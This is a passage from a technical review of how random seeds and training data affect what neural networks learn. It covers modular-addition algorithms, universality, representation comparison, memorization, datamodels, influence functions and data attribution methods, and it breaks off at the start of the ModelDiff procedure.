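To sort networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues based two measurements on the differences between the two formulas. The first compares how the scores respond to a small change in a's point and to the same change in b's. In a pizza the two responses match, because the network uses only the sum of the points, while in a clock they generally differ. On this measure, where 100% is a perfect match, a typical pizza network scored 99% and a typical clock 33%. The second measures how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, which should be a great deal in a pizza and hardly at all in a clock.

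They then trained many one-layer transformers with p = 59 and varied how much of the attention mechanism each one had. If M is the table of attention amounts that a network computes and J is a table in which every entry is 1, the network used

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

with the attention rate α drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each run. At low rates the networks became pizzas and at high rates clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary moved to a higher rate. The explanation Zhong and colleagues suggest is that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but does little for attention. At a width of 1,024, eight times the usual one, they eventually found a pizza in a network with its attention fully intact. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that treat some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

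The map leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional loops, using methods that nobody has worked out. Nearly every run also had a different attention rate, so the map shows how the method changes with the settings. Estimating how often any one recipe produces a clock would take many seeds at the same settings.

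### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose you want to identify a whole number below 91, which is 7 × 13. Several numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

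A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to supply such clues. Instead, each neuron gives an approximate clue by becoming active when the answer lies on a certain arc of its circle. Circles of different frequencies place different numbers close together, so the overlap of several arcs singles out the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. In the clocks, pizzas and plain networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew about that slowly. When they replaced p by 66, which does have factors, networks of all kinds tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders.

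They acknowledge that the details differ, and compare the two methods to two programs that search a maze by the same strategy but store their data in different formats.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that even the details are nearly the same. They start from an earlier finding that most first-layer neurons receive an input of the form

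cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If φ and ψ are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

For any φ, the neuron receives a weighted sum of two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. A layer in which each neuron's two shifts are equal therefore holds a pizza rather than a clock. If the two shifts are unrelated, the layer holds four separate quantities, which trace out a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and this isn't a clock either.

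The researchers trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If the shifts are equal, a and b should be the same in that pair. This was nearly true both for networks with uniform attention and for networks with ordinary attention, which were supposed to be clocks. Only a plain network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their points, learned the torus. The researchers also downloaded one clock and one pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the groups of neurons they examined, as expected of a pizza.

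This is good evidence that the first layer of a supposed clock looks much like a pizza, but the networks are not identical. The differences between the two kinds were small but statistically significant, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a term that depends directly on a + b, which is what a clock computes. The first of Zhong and colleagues' measurements still separated the two kinds fairly well, with some overlap. The two teams' recipes also penalized large weights differently and held back different shares of the data for testing, so their populations may not have contained the same mixture of methods.

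A further paper finds variation at a finer level. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish the algorithm from the circuit, meaning the set of neurons that carries it out. They trained networks with many versions of gradient descent, and every version that learned to generalize arrived at the same circle-based algorithm. But the number of neurons taking part differed. If aⱼ is the overall strength of neuron j's outgoing connections, the effective number of neurons is

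(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

which equals the full count when all the strengths are the same and 1 when a single neuron does everything. One training rule gave about 154 out of 256 and another about 254, with little variation between seeds. The difference has practical effects. Networks that spread the work widely coped better when the researchers deleted neurons, while the more concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

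### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set where any two members combine to give another member of the set, according to a few simple rules. Another example is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups to study how much of a mechanism is common to all runs.

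They proposed an algorithm that would work for any group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each member of the group, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the right answer.
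3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. If c is right, the two cancel and leave the identity matrix, for which this sum is as large as possible.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the clock algorithm. Each frequency is a different representation. The group of card shuffles has six representations that a network could usefully combine. The simplest is a single number, which is +1 if the shuffle amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number.

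Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and found signs of this algorithm in all of them. They then trained 50 networks on the card shuffles, changing only the seed, and the networks learned different sets of representations. Most runs learned two, typically the even-or-odd one and a four-dimensional one, but some learned more, and some learned others. The researchers had expected networks to learn the lowest-dimensional representations that would solve the task. The networks tended to do so, but they often learned five-dimensional ones as well, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

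From this, they distinguished two forms of universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar mechanisms. The strong form holds that every run has the same components, while the weak form holds that every run follows the same principles but implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They considered their results compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and concluded that reverse-engineering a single network is not enough. Even the arbitrary part follows a pattern specific to the recipe, since some representations appeared in most of the 50 runs and one appeared in none.

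### What counts as the same

The simplest way to compare two networks is to look for matching neurons, meaning pairs that respond to the same inputs. This test is also the strictest, because two networks may hold the same information but divide it among their neurons differently.

A second approach compares whole layers and ignores how each layer divides the work. Give both networks the same n inputs and write down the activity of one layer as a table X with n rows and one column per neuron, and that of the other network's layer as Y. After subtracting each column's average, a common measure called linear CKA is

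‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if one layer's activity is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if nothing in one is correlated with anything in the other.

A third approach is to join the first half of one network to the second half of another, train a simple connecting layer between them, and test whether the hybrid still works. The layer has to be simple because a powerful one could itself do the computation meant for the second network. Finally, researchers can reverse-engineer both networks and compare their algorithms, as in the studies of modular addition.

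These methods can give opposite results for the same pair of networks. For example, one clock network for p = 59 might use frequencies 3, 17 and 44, while another uses 5, 8 and 20. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so the circles in one network have no linear relation to those in the other.

| Comparison | Verdict on the two clocks |
|---|---|
| Answers | Identical |
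| Matching neurons | Almost no matches |
| Linear CKA between their circles | 0 |
| Swapping halves through a linear connector | Fails |
| Algorithm | The same |

Such pairs would be common. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and if every network picked three at random, 71% of pairs would share none. McCracken and colleagues made neurons with different frequencies comparable by relabelling the numbers so that every circle has a frequency of 1. But only someone who already understands the algorithm would know that this relabelling is the right one. Without that knowledge, a CKA of 0 would look like proof that the two networks have nothing in common.

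### Recurrent networks

Neuroscientists met the same problem in recurrent networks, which they often use as models of the brain. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and keep an internal state h, which each new input x updates:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

Researchers study how such a network works by looking for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. They then check whether the network returns to each fixed point after a small change to its state or moves away from it. This gives them a map of the fixed points and how the state moves between them.

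Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) drew such maps for thousands of networks in *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*. The networks spanned several common architectures and learned simple tasks from neuroscience. In one task, a network receives occasional up or down pulses on three channels and has to remember the latest pulse on each. Networks store the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube.

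The geometry of the networks' activity depended heavily on the architecture, so two networks could score as quite different on measures of the same family as CKA. But the layout of the fixed points and the paths between them was often the same for every architecture. Some of this agreement is expected, because a network that has to hold any of eight memories indefinitely needs about eight stable fixed points. However, the paths between those points could have differed, and the task also allowed the geometry to vary.

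Whether a population is uniform can also depend on the level of analysis. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and measured how much they varied in their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, their dynamics and their weights.

| Change to the recipe | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
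|---|---|---|
| A more complex task | Less | More |
| Training that changes the network's internal features more | Less | More |
| A larger network | Less | Less |
| A penalty that favours simpler connections | Less | Less |

The first row fits the idea that a harder task can be solved in fewer ways, which forces runs towards similar dynamics. But the weights that produced those dynamics became less alike. The first two changes had mixed effects on behaviour, while the last two made it more uniform. A researcher who wants one network's mechanism to hold for the others can therefore choose a recipe that makes this more likely, although these results come from small networks and simple tasks.

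### Image classifiers and language models

Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a large network completely, so studies of larger models compare parts of them. In *Individual Differences Among Deep Neural Network Models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but their internal representations differed considerably, especially in the later layers. The networks placed the classes in similar positions relative to one another and differed mainly in how they arranged the individual images within each class. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that neuroscientists should base their conclusions on groups of networks, as they do with experimental subjects.

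In language models, very few neurons have exact counterparts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared how neurons in five GPT-2 models, trained with different seeds, responded to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Only 1 to 5% of neurons responded to the same text in all the models. As the two clocks illustrate, the models may still share a computation that is spread over neurons that don't match one to one.

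Larger components may be easier to compare. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention, to learn how a model distinguishes the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the word, and checked how well these distances predicted people's judgements of how related the two meanings were. They also measured how strongly each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

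They did this at all 154 checkpoints for nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the set that van der Wal and colleagues assembled. In every seed, the ability to separate meanings changed sharply at about the same point early in training, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

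The function of these heads is less certain than their location. In the standard release of the model, Rivière and Trott found that disabling the two most promising heads in layer 3 made the model worse at separating meanings, and by more than disabling two other heads in that layer. But when they put extra words between the cue and the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads mostly attended to "of". It seems to attend to whatever word comes just before, which in the original sentences happened to be the useful one. The researchers did not repeat the disabling experiment on the nine seeds, so for those the evidence shows where attention goes but not what it causes. The model is also tiny and not good at the task. Its distances explained only 15% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 52% for the larger Pythia-410M.

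### When the tool varies too

Many researchers now study language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally each feature stands for something recognizable, such as legal language or the names of cities. But the autoencoder is itself trained with a random seed.

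In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of one language model, Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random seeds. In one case, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. The model was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent than others. They conclude that such a list of features is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

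This makes it risky to compare two models by training one autoencoder on each. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a 27% match between models is close to the highest this method could show, so it is little evidence that the models differ. If only 10% match, most of the mismatch probably reflects a real difference between the models. Training several autoencoders on each model helps because the agreement within a model gives a baseline for the agreement between models. Chang and colleagues did something similar for jailbreaks when they corrected the correlation between two models for the unreliability of each model's own profile.

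Explanations can also differ because of how people interpret networks by hand, rather than because of the seeds. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined the same kind of network, trained on the same card shuffles, and reached a different conclusion. According to that paper, the network sorts the shuffles into classes, for example by where a certain card ends up, and combines several such classifications to find the answer.

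Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The weights store a small set of directions, and the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed only rearrange them. For example, the four-dimensional representation can have five evenly spaced directions, which the matrices shuffle in the same way as the five cards. This structure explains much of what each earlier team had seen.

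To check their explanation without relying on anyone's judgement, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof. For each trained network, a program builds the idealized network that the explanation describes, calculates how much it favours the right answers, and then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof supports the explanation only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

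The new explanation did so about three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network. For the other 55%, the new explanation may be wrong, or it may be correct but missing details that matter to the proof.

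## How do the training data shift the distribution of models?

Most of the populations described so far were trained with different random seeds on the same training set. To find out how the data affect the distribution of models, a researcher can train a second population on a changed training set, again with different seeds, and compare it with the first. The smallest change is to add or remove one example.

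### Memorization

Suppose the researcher in the tomato example adds one correctly labelled photograph of an unripe tomato to the training set and trains another 100 models. Ninety-six of them label that photograph correctly. Of the original 100, which were trained without it, only the 30 that rely on shape label it correctly. Adding the photograph raises a model's chance of labelling it correctly from 0.30 to 0.96, a difference of 0.66.

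Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, call this difference memorization. For an algorithm A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where f is a model trained on S, f₋ᵢ is a model trained on S without example i, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. An ordinary red tomato scores about 0, because models label it correctly whether or not they have seen it. A cucumber that somebody mislabelled as a tomato may score close to 1, because models repeat the mistake only if it was in their training data.

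The memorization score of 0.66 describes the training recipe rather than any single model, since each model labels the photograph either correctly or incorrectly. The same subtraction for a test image gives the training example's influence on that image. If adding the new photograph to the training set raises the share of models that recognize a second unripe tomato in a test image from 30% to 45%, its influence on that image is 0.15.

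Measuring memorization directly would take a separate population for every example. To get a standard error of 0.1 for each of 50,000 examples, a researcher would need about 50,000/0.1², or five million, runs. Feldman and Zhang reused the same models for every example instead:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a model on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times. They trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), and 2,000 for ImageNet.
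3. For each example, compare the models that had it in their training data with the models that did not.

Of 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained with any given example and 1,200 without it. Feldman and Zhang's error bound gives a standard error of at most about 0.035 for every example at once. However, the estimate describes models trained on only 70% of the data, averaged over the choice of the other examples.

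About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images, so the memorized images were more useful than average. Feldman had earlier proposed that memorization helps because many classes contain rare varieties with only one or two training examples, and a model can get similar test images right only by memorizing those examples.

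In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 were paired with only one training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, which were a flaw in how the data set was collected. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and these usually showed different scenes that looked alike.

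Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the compute this experiment needs by training one network on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This failed because the excluded images had already shaped the layers that all these models shared. Just 38 images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

### Predicting a model from its training set

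The influence of single examples does not directly tell us what would happen if a hundred of them were missing. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, addressed this by treating training itself as something to predict. A datamodel is a simple function that takes a list of the training examples used and predicts how a model trained on them will respond to one chosen image. They built it in five steps:

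1. Choose a target image x.
2. Draw a random half of the training set.
3. Train a network on that half from scratch and record its margin on x, which is its score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which examples were in the training set.

The result is the equation

g(S′) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ · 1[i ∈ S′]

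where S′ is the subset and 1[i ∈ S′] is 1 if it includes example i and 0 otherwise. The weight θᵢ is the amount that example i adds to the predicted margin. The regression includes a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, since few training images should matter for any one target. This helps a great deal. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 models predicted worse than a fit to 10,000 models with it.

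Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on halves of CIFAR-10, at 17 seconds each, and almost three million more on subsets of other sizes. They reused the same networks for every target, so they could fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images.

They then drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. The datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with these averages. This result concerns the mean of the model distribution, and individual runs still vary around it.

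The predictions also remained accurate when Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, although they had fitted the regression only to half-sized sets. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.96. They also used the datamodels to find the training images that a prediction depended on. For about half of 300 sampled test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough.

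Datamodels are closely related to Feldman and Zhang's estimates. When each subset is a random half of the data, the regression weight for an example is essentially the average output of models trained with it minus the average output of models trained without it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the two methods agree up to a change of scale if the output is whether the model is right or wrong, the regression has no penalty and the number of models is very large.

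### When effects do not add up

In a linear function, the effect of removing two examples is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that a test photograph has two near-duplicates in the training set, and that models classify it correctly (output 1) if they were trained on at least one of them and incorrectly (output 0) otherwise. Removing one duplicate then leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

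The datamodel's weights depend on α, the fraction of the data in each subset. The output is always 1 when a subset includes the first duplicate, and otherwise is 1 only when the subset includes the second, which happens with probability α. Including the first duplicate therefore raises the average output from α to 1, so each duplicate gets a weight of 1 − α.

| Fraction of the data in each subset | Predicted effect of removing one (truth: 0) | Predicted effect of removing both (truth: 1) |
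|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

No value of α gives the right prediction for both removals. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real datamodels. Datamodels fitted to small subsets revealed the effects of large groups of similar images, while those fitted to large subsets were better at isolating a few individual images. Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why a linear function works as well as it does.

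A datamodel also uses only whether each example is present, not its content, so it cannot predict the effect of adding a new example. And because it predicts an average over runs, it does not predict whether a change to the data will make the runs vary more.

### Changes in spread

If 45% of models recognize an unripe tomato, that figure describes the whole distribution of answers, because each answer is yes or no. The spread of a continuous output, such as a loss or a predicted price, can change while its average stays the same.

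Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define the distributional influence of an example as any measure of the difference between two distributions. Let X be the output of a model trained on all the data and Y the output of one trained without the example. They give three versions:

- Mean influence is E[X] − E[Y].
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X).
- Wasserstein influence is W₂(X, Y), which measures how far the outputs in one population would have to move to match the other.

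To calculate W₂ for two equally large populations, sort the outputs in each, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and take the root mean square of the gaps. If both distributions are bell curves, this becomes

W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

In the following invented case, the two kinds of influence pick out different examples.

| Training set | Mean output | Standard deviation | W₂ from the full set |
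|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Without example A | 12 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Without example B | 10.5 | 4 | 3.0 |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve to a small set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and this point had the largest Wasserstein influence. In a second experiment, they identified handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance between runs while barely changing the mean, and confirmed this by retraining. A developer could remove such examples to make a training recipe more repeatable.

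The effect of a single training example is usually hard to detect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small networks with and without individual images and tested whether the change in loss on each test image could be distinguished from the variation between runs. The average p-value was 0.69 with 500 CIFAR-10 training images and random starting weights, and 0.33 with 150 handwritten digits. They found clear and consistent effects for some pairs of training and test images, but such pairs were rare, and they recommend trusting attributions only in those cases.

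Mlodozeniec and colleagues see this as a problem of sample size. Removing one example shifts the distribution only slightly, so detecting the shift takes many runs. If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the earlier formula for detecting a difference gives about 2,100 runs for each population.

### Influence functions

Retraining on that scale is impossible for large models. Researchers often use influence functions instead, a tool from classical statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. The method gives the example slightly less weight in the loss and works out where the lowest point of the loss would move. If θ is the list of trained weights and N is the number of training examples, removing example k changes θ by about

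(1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ)

The gradient ∇ℓₖ is the direction in which the loss on example k rises fastest. Removing the example from training shifts the weights that way, because training no longer minimizes its loss. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ, and its inverse makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that serves as a guess for ten data points. The loss for each point is half its squared distance from θ, so the best guess is the mean. If the mean is 5 and one of the points is 14, the gradient for that point is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature is 1. Removing the point should therefore change θ by −9/10 = −0.9, to 4.1. The true mean of the other nine points is 4.0.

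This reasoning assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, which is false for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different justification. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how its final weights would change if one example counted slightly less throughout. They prove that, under technical assumptions, this change approaches the influence function at whichever low point the run reaches, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat.

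A researcher can therefore take a population of models trained on all the data and shift each one by its own influence function to get approximate draws from the distribution that training without a given example would produce. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training.

But each model moves only a little and stays near the low point it had already reached. If removing a training example would send some runs into a different basin (the hundred BERTs split between two), the shifted population would not show that change.

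### How would this model have turned out?

All the methods so far describe what happens when someone trains new models. To study one particular model instead, Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness in training. Let w be a list with one number per training example, where 1 means that the example counts normally and 0 means that it is absent. The model's output is then an ordinary function f(w). Their method, MAGIC, approximates it by

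f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂wᵢ

where f(1) is the output with every example included. The derivatives are again an influence function. But MAGIC calculates them exactly, by working backwards through every step of the training run, while other methods estimate them from the final weights or a few checkpoints.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the actual losses with those predicted by MAGIC. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than guessing on the second. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, because its linear approximation gets worse further from the full training set.

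Summers and Dinneen found that training amplifies even the smallest change to a starting weight. If it always did so, no derivative could predict the effect of removing an example. MAGIC therefore works only when training is smooth, meaning that small changes to w cause small changes in the derivatives. Many standard recipes do not meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps in the ordinary way and treat the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks become much less sensitive soon after training begins. But MAGIC then cannot account for the effects of the data in those first steps.

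The question also has a definite answer only if the hardware is repeatable, since the same seed can otherwise give a different model.

### From one seed to all of them

Averaging perfect single-model answers over all seeds gives the mean influence:

E[f(S; seed) − f(S₋ᵢ; seed)] = E[f(S; seed)] − E[f(S₋ᵢ; seed)]

Here S₋ᵢ is the training set without example i. The left side averages the effect over individual models, and the right side is the difference between the two populations' averages. If we could perfectly predict the effect on each model, we would also know the change in spread, because we would know the new output of every run.

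How individual models changed cannot be worked out from the averages. In the tomato example, the new photograph raised the share of models that recognized another unripe tomato from 30% to 45%. It could have corrected 15 models in every hundred and harmed none, or corrected 30 and made 15 others go wrong. The averages are the same in both cases, so the owner of one model cannot tell from them whether the photograph helped it, harmed it or made no difference.

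### What attribution costs in 2026

MAGIC has to go back through the training run separately for each test example, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a single seed takes as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. Ten seeds would take at least as much as the 300,000 runs used to fit the datamodels.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation with SPELL, a method for predicting the results of retraining. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of test examples, and a few well-chosen combinations may provide most of the information that a separate pass for each example would. They tested SPELL on 500 examples at a time, again scoring its predictions by rank correlation after removing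 a random 1% of the data.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model with 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

With a fifth of the passes, SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's accuracy. It outperformed the other low-compute methods tested at this budget, but no method yet gives near-perfect predictions for many test examples with little compute. The language model scores cover only fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, and all the runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint.

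Assuming that effects add up causes errors that more computing power cannot correct. For the two near-duplicates, let u and v be the degrees to which training ignores each one, from 0 (fully included) to 1 (removed). If the output is 1 − uv, its derivative with respect to either variable is zero at the full data set, so a method like MAGIC predicts that removing both will change nothing. The output actually falls from 1 to 0, entirely because of the product uv.

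*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method that accounts for interactions between pairs of training examples. A training set of 50,000 examples has over a billion pairs, too many to measure one by one, so the method varies the weights of all the examples together in a random direction. It records how the trained model responds, including the curvature of that response, and repeats this for many directions. Combining the records gives an estimate of how the model would respond to removing any small set of examples.

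Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if training is stable, meaning here that the effects of combinations of examples shrink fast enough as the combinations get larger. The compute and storage needed grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 would take about 100 times the compute of ordinary training, and an error of 0.01 about 10,000 times. The evidence that real training is stable comes from a few experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

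### When only the finished model is available

Many people who want to know what shaped a model did not train it, and may have the weights and the data but not the training program or the checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody in this situation can measure how much an example contributed to the model. It proposes measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead.

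Their standard is further training. Starting from the finished weights, train one copy a little longer on all the data and another on all the data except example i. The score is

E[g(copy trained without i) − g(copy trained on everything)]

where g is the output of interest and the average is over the random order of the data. The second copy is necessary because most networks have not fully converged, so further training would change them even if nothing were missing.

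| Method | Comparison | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained populations and datamodels | New runs with and without the example | The recipe |
| MAGIC | The same run, with the same seed, with and without the example | One training run |
| Further training | The finished model, trained slightly longer with and without the example | One set of final weights |

The answers can differ widely. Suppose that in one run a single photograph tipped the network towards colour during the first few hundred steps, and the network then settled in that basin. MAGIC is meant to measure that early effect. Further training without the photograph would probably leave the network relying on colour, so a score based on further training would be near zero. The photograph's average effect across many seeds might also be small, if it appeared too late in other runs to matter.

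Wei and colleagues argue that influence functions and similar methods are better understood as approximations to further training, though many researchers have judged them by how well they predict retraining. They tested eight such methods on tables, images and text. The simplest methods, which compare the gradients of a training example and a test example, often closely matched the effect of a small amount of further training, but they became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more consistent but never as accurate as the simple methods at their best.

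### When the model produces its own data

All these methods assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. This is not true of reinforcement learning, which is now a common part of post-training. The model learns from its own attempts, so removing one would change the attempts that come after it.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to ask what one such attempt contributed. The first replays the recorded data without letting the model learn from that attempt. The second also prevents the model from learning from the attempt, but lets it collect new data afterward. Suppose a model tries an unusual method once, earns a high reward and goes on to use the method hundreds of times. In a replay, the model still learns the method from the hundreds of later successes in the record, so the first attempt seems to matter little. If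 the model collects new data instead, it may never try the method again.

Rege gives an example in which the two answers have opposite signs, so an experience that seems to help in a replay is harmful, or the reverse. Rege also proves that a researcher cannot in general recover the second answer from replays alone, even with the results of replaying every possible record. The logged data are enough if the model affects later data only through its choice of actions, the researcher knows the probabilities of those choices, and the original model had some chance of making every choice that the altered one would make. Otherwise the researcher needs a model of the environment or has to let altered copies of the learner collect new data.

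## How can two learning algorithms be compared?

Researchers usually compare two learning algorithms by their test accuracy. From this they can see which one does better on familiar data, but not what the two sets of models have learned. Shah and colleagues cite a group of ImageNet classifiers whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, even though some relied on shape much more than others.

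Training one model with each algorithm is not enough to compare them. Suppose that the tomato recipe gives a colour model in 70% of runs, and that a lower learning rate would reduce this to 40%. A researcher who trains one network at each rate will see no difference 46% of the time. Another 12% of the time she will see the difference reversed, with a shape model at the old rate and a colour model at the new one. Training a hundred networks at each rate would almost certainly reveal the difference.

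But she found it only because she had already thought to test unripe tomatoes. Shah and colleagues designed their method, ModelDiff, for cases in which nobody knows what to test.

### From training examples to a spider web

The aim of ModelDiff is to find an edit to the input that changes the predictions of one algorithm's models but not the other's. If L₁(x, y) is the loss of a model from the first algorithm on image x with label y, the effect of an edit F is

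E[L₁(F(x), y) − L₁(x, y)]

averaged over images and training runs. This should be large for one algorithm and small for the other. Some edits meet that condition but teach us nothing, such as a change to the pixels that is too faint to see but happens to fool one set of models. The edit should therefore add something that occurs naturally in the data and that a person can recognize.

There are too many possible edits to search through them all, so the method starts from the training data. If two sets of models rely on different features, they should also depend on different training examples.

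1. Fit a datamodel for every test image under each algorithm, using the same training set. Each datamodel is a list of weights, one per training image. Scale every list to length 1.
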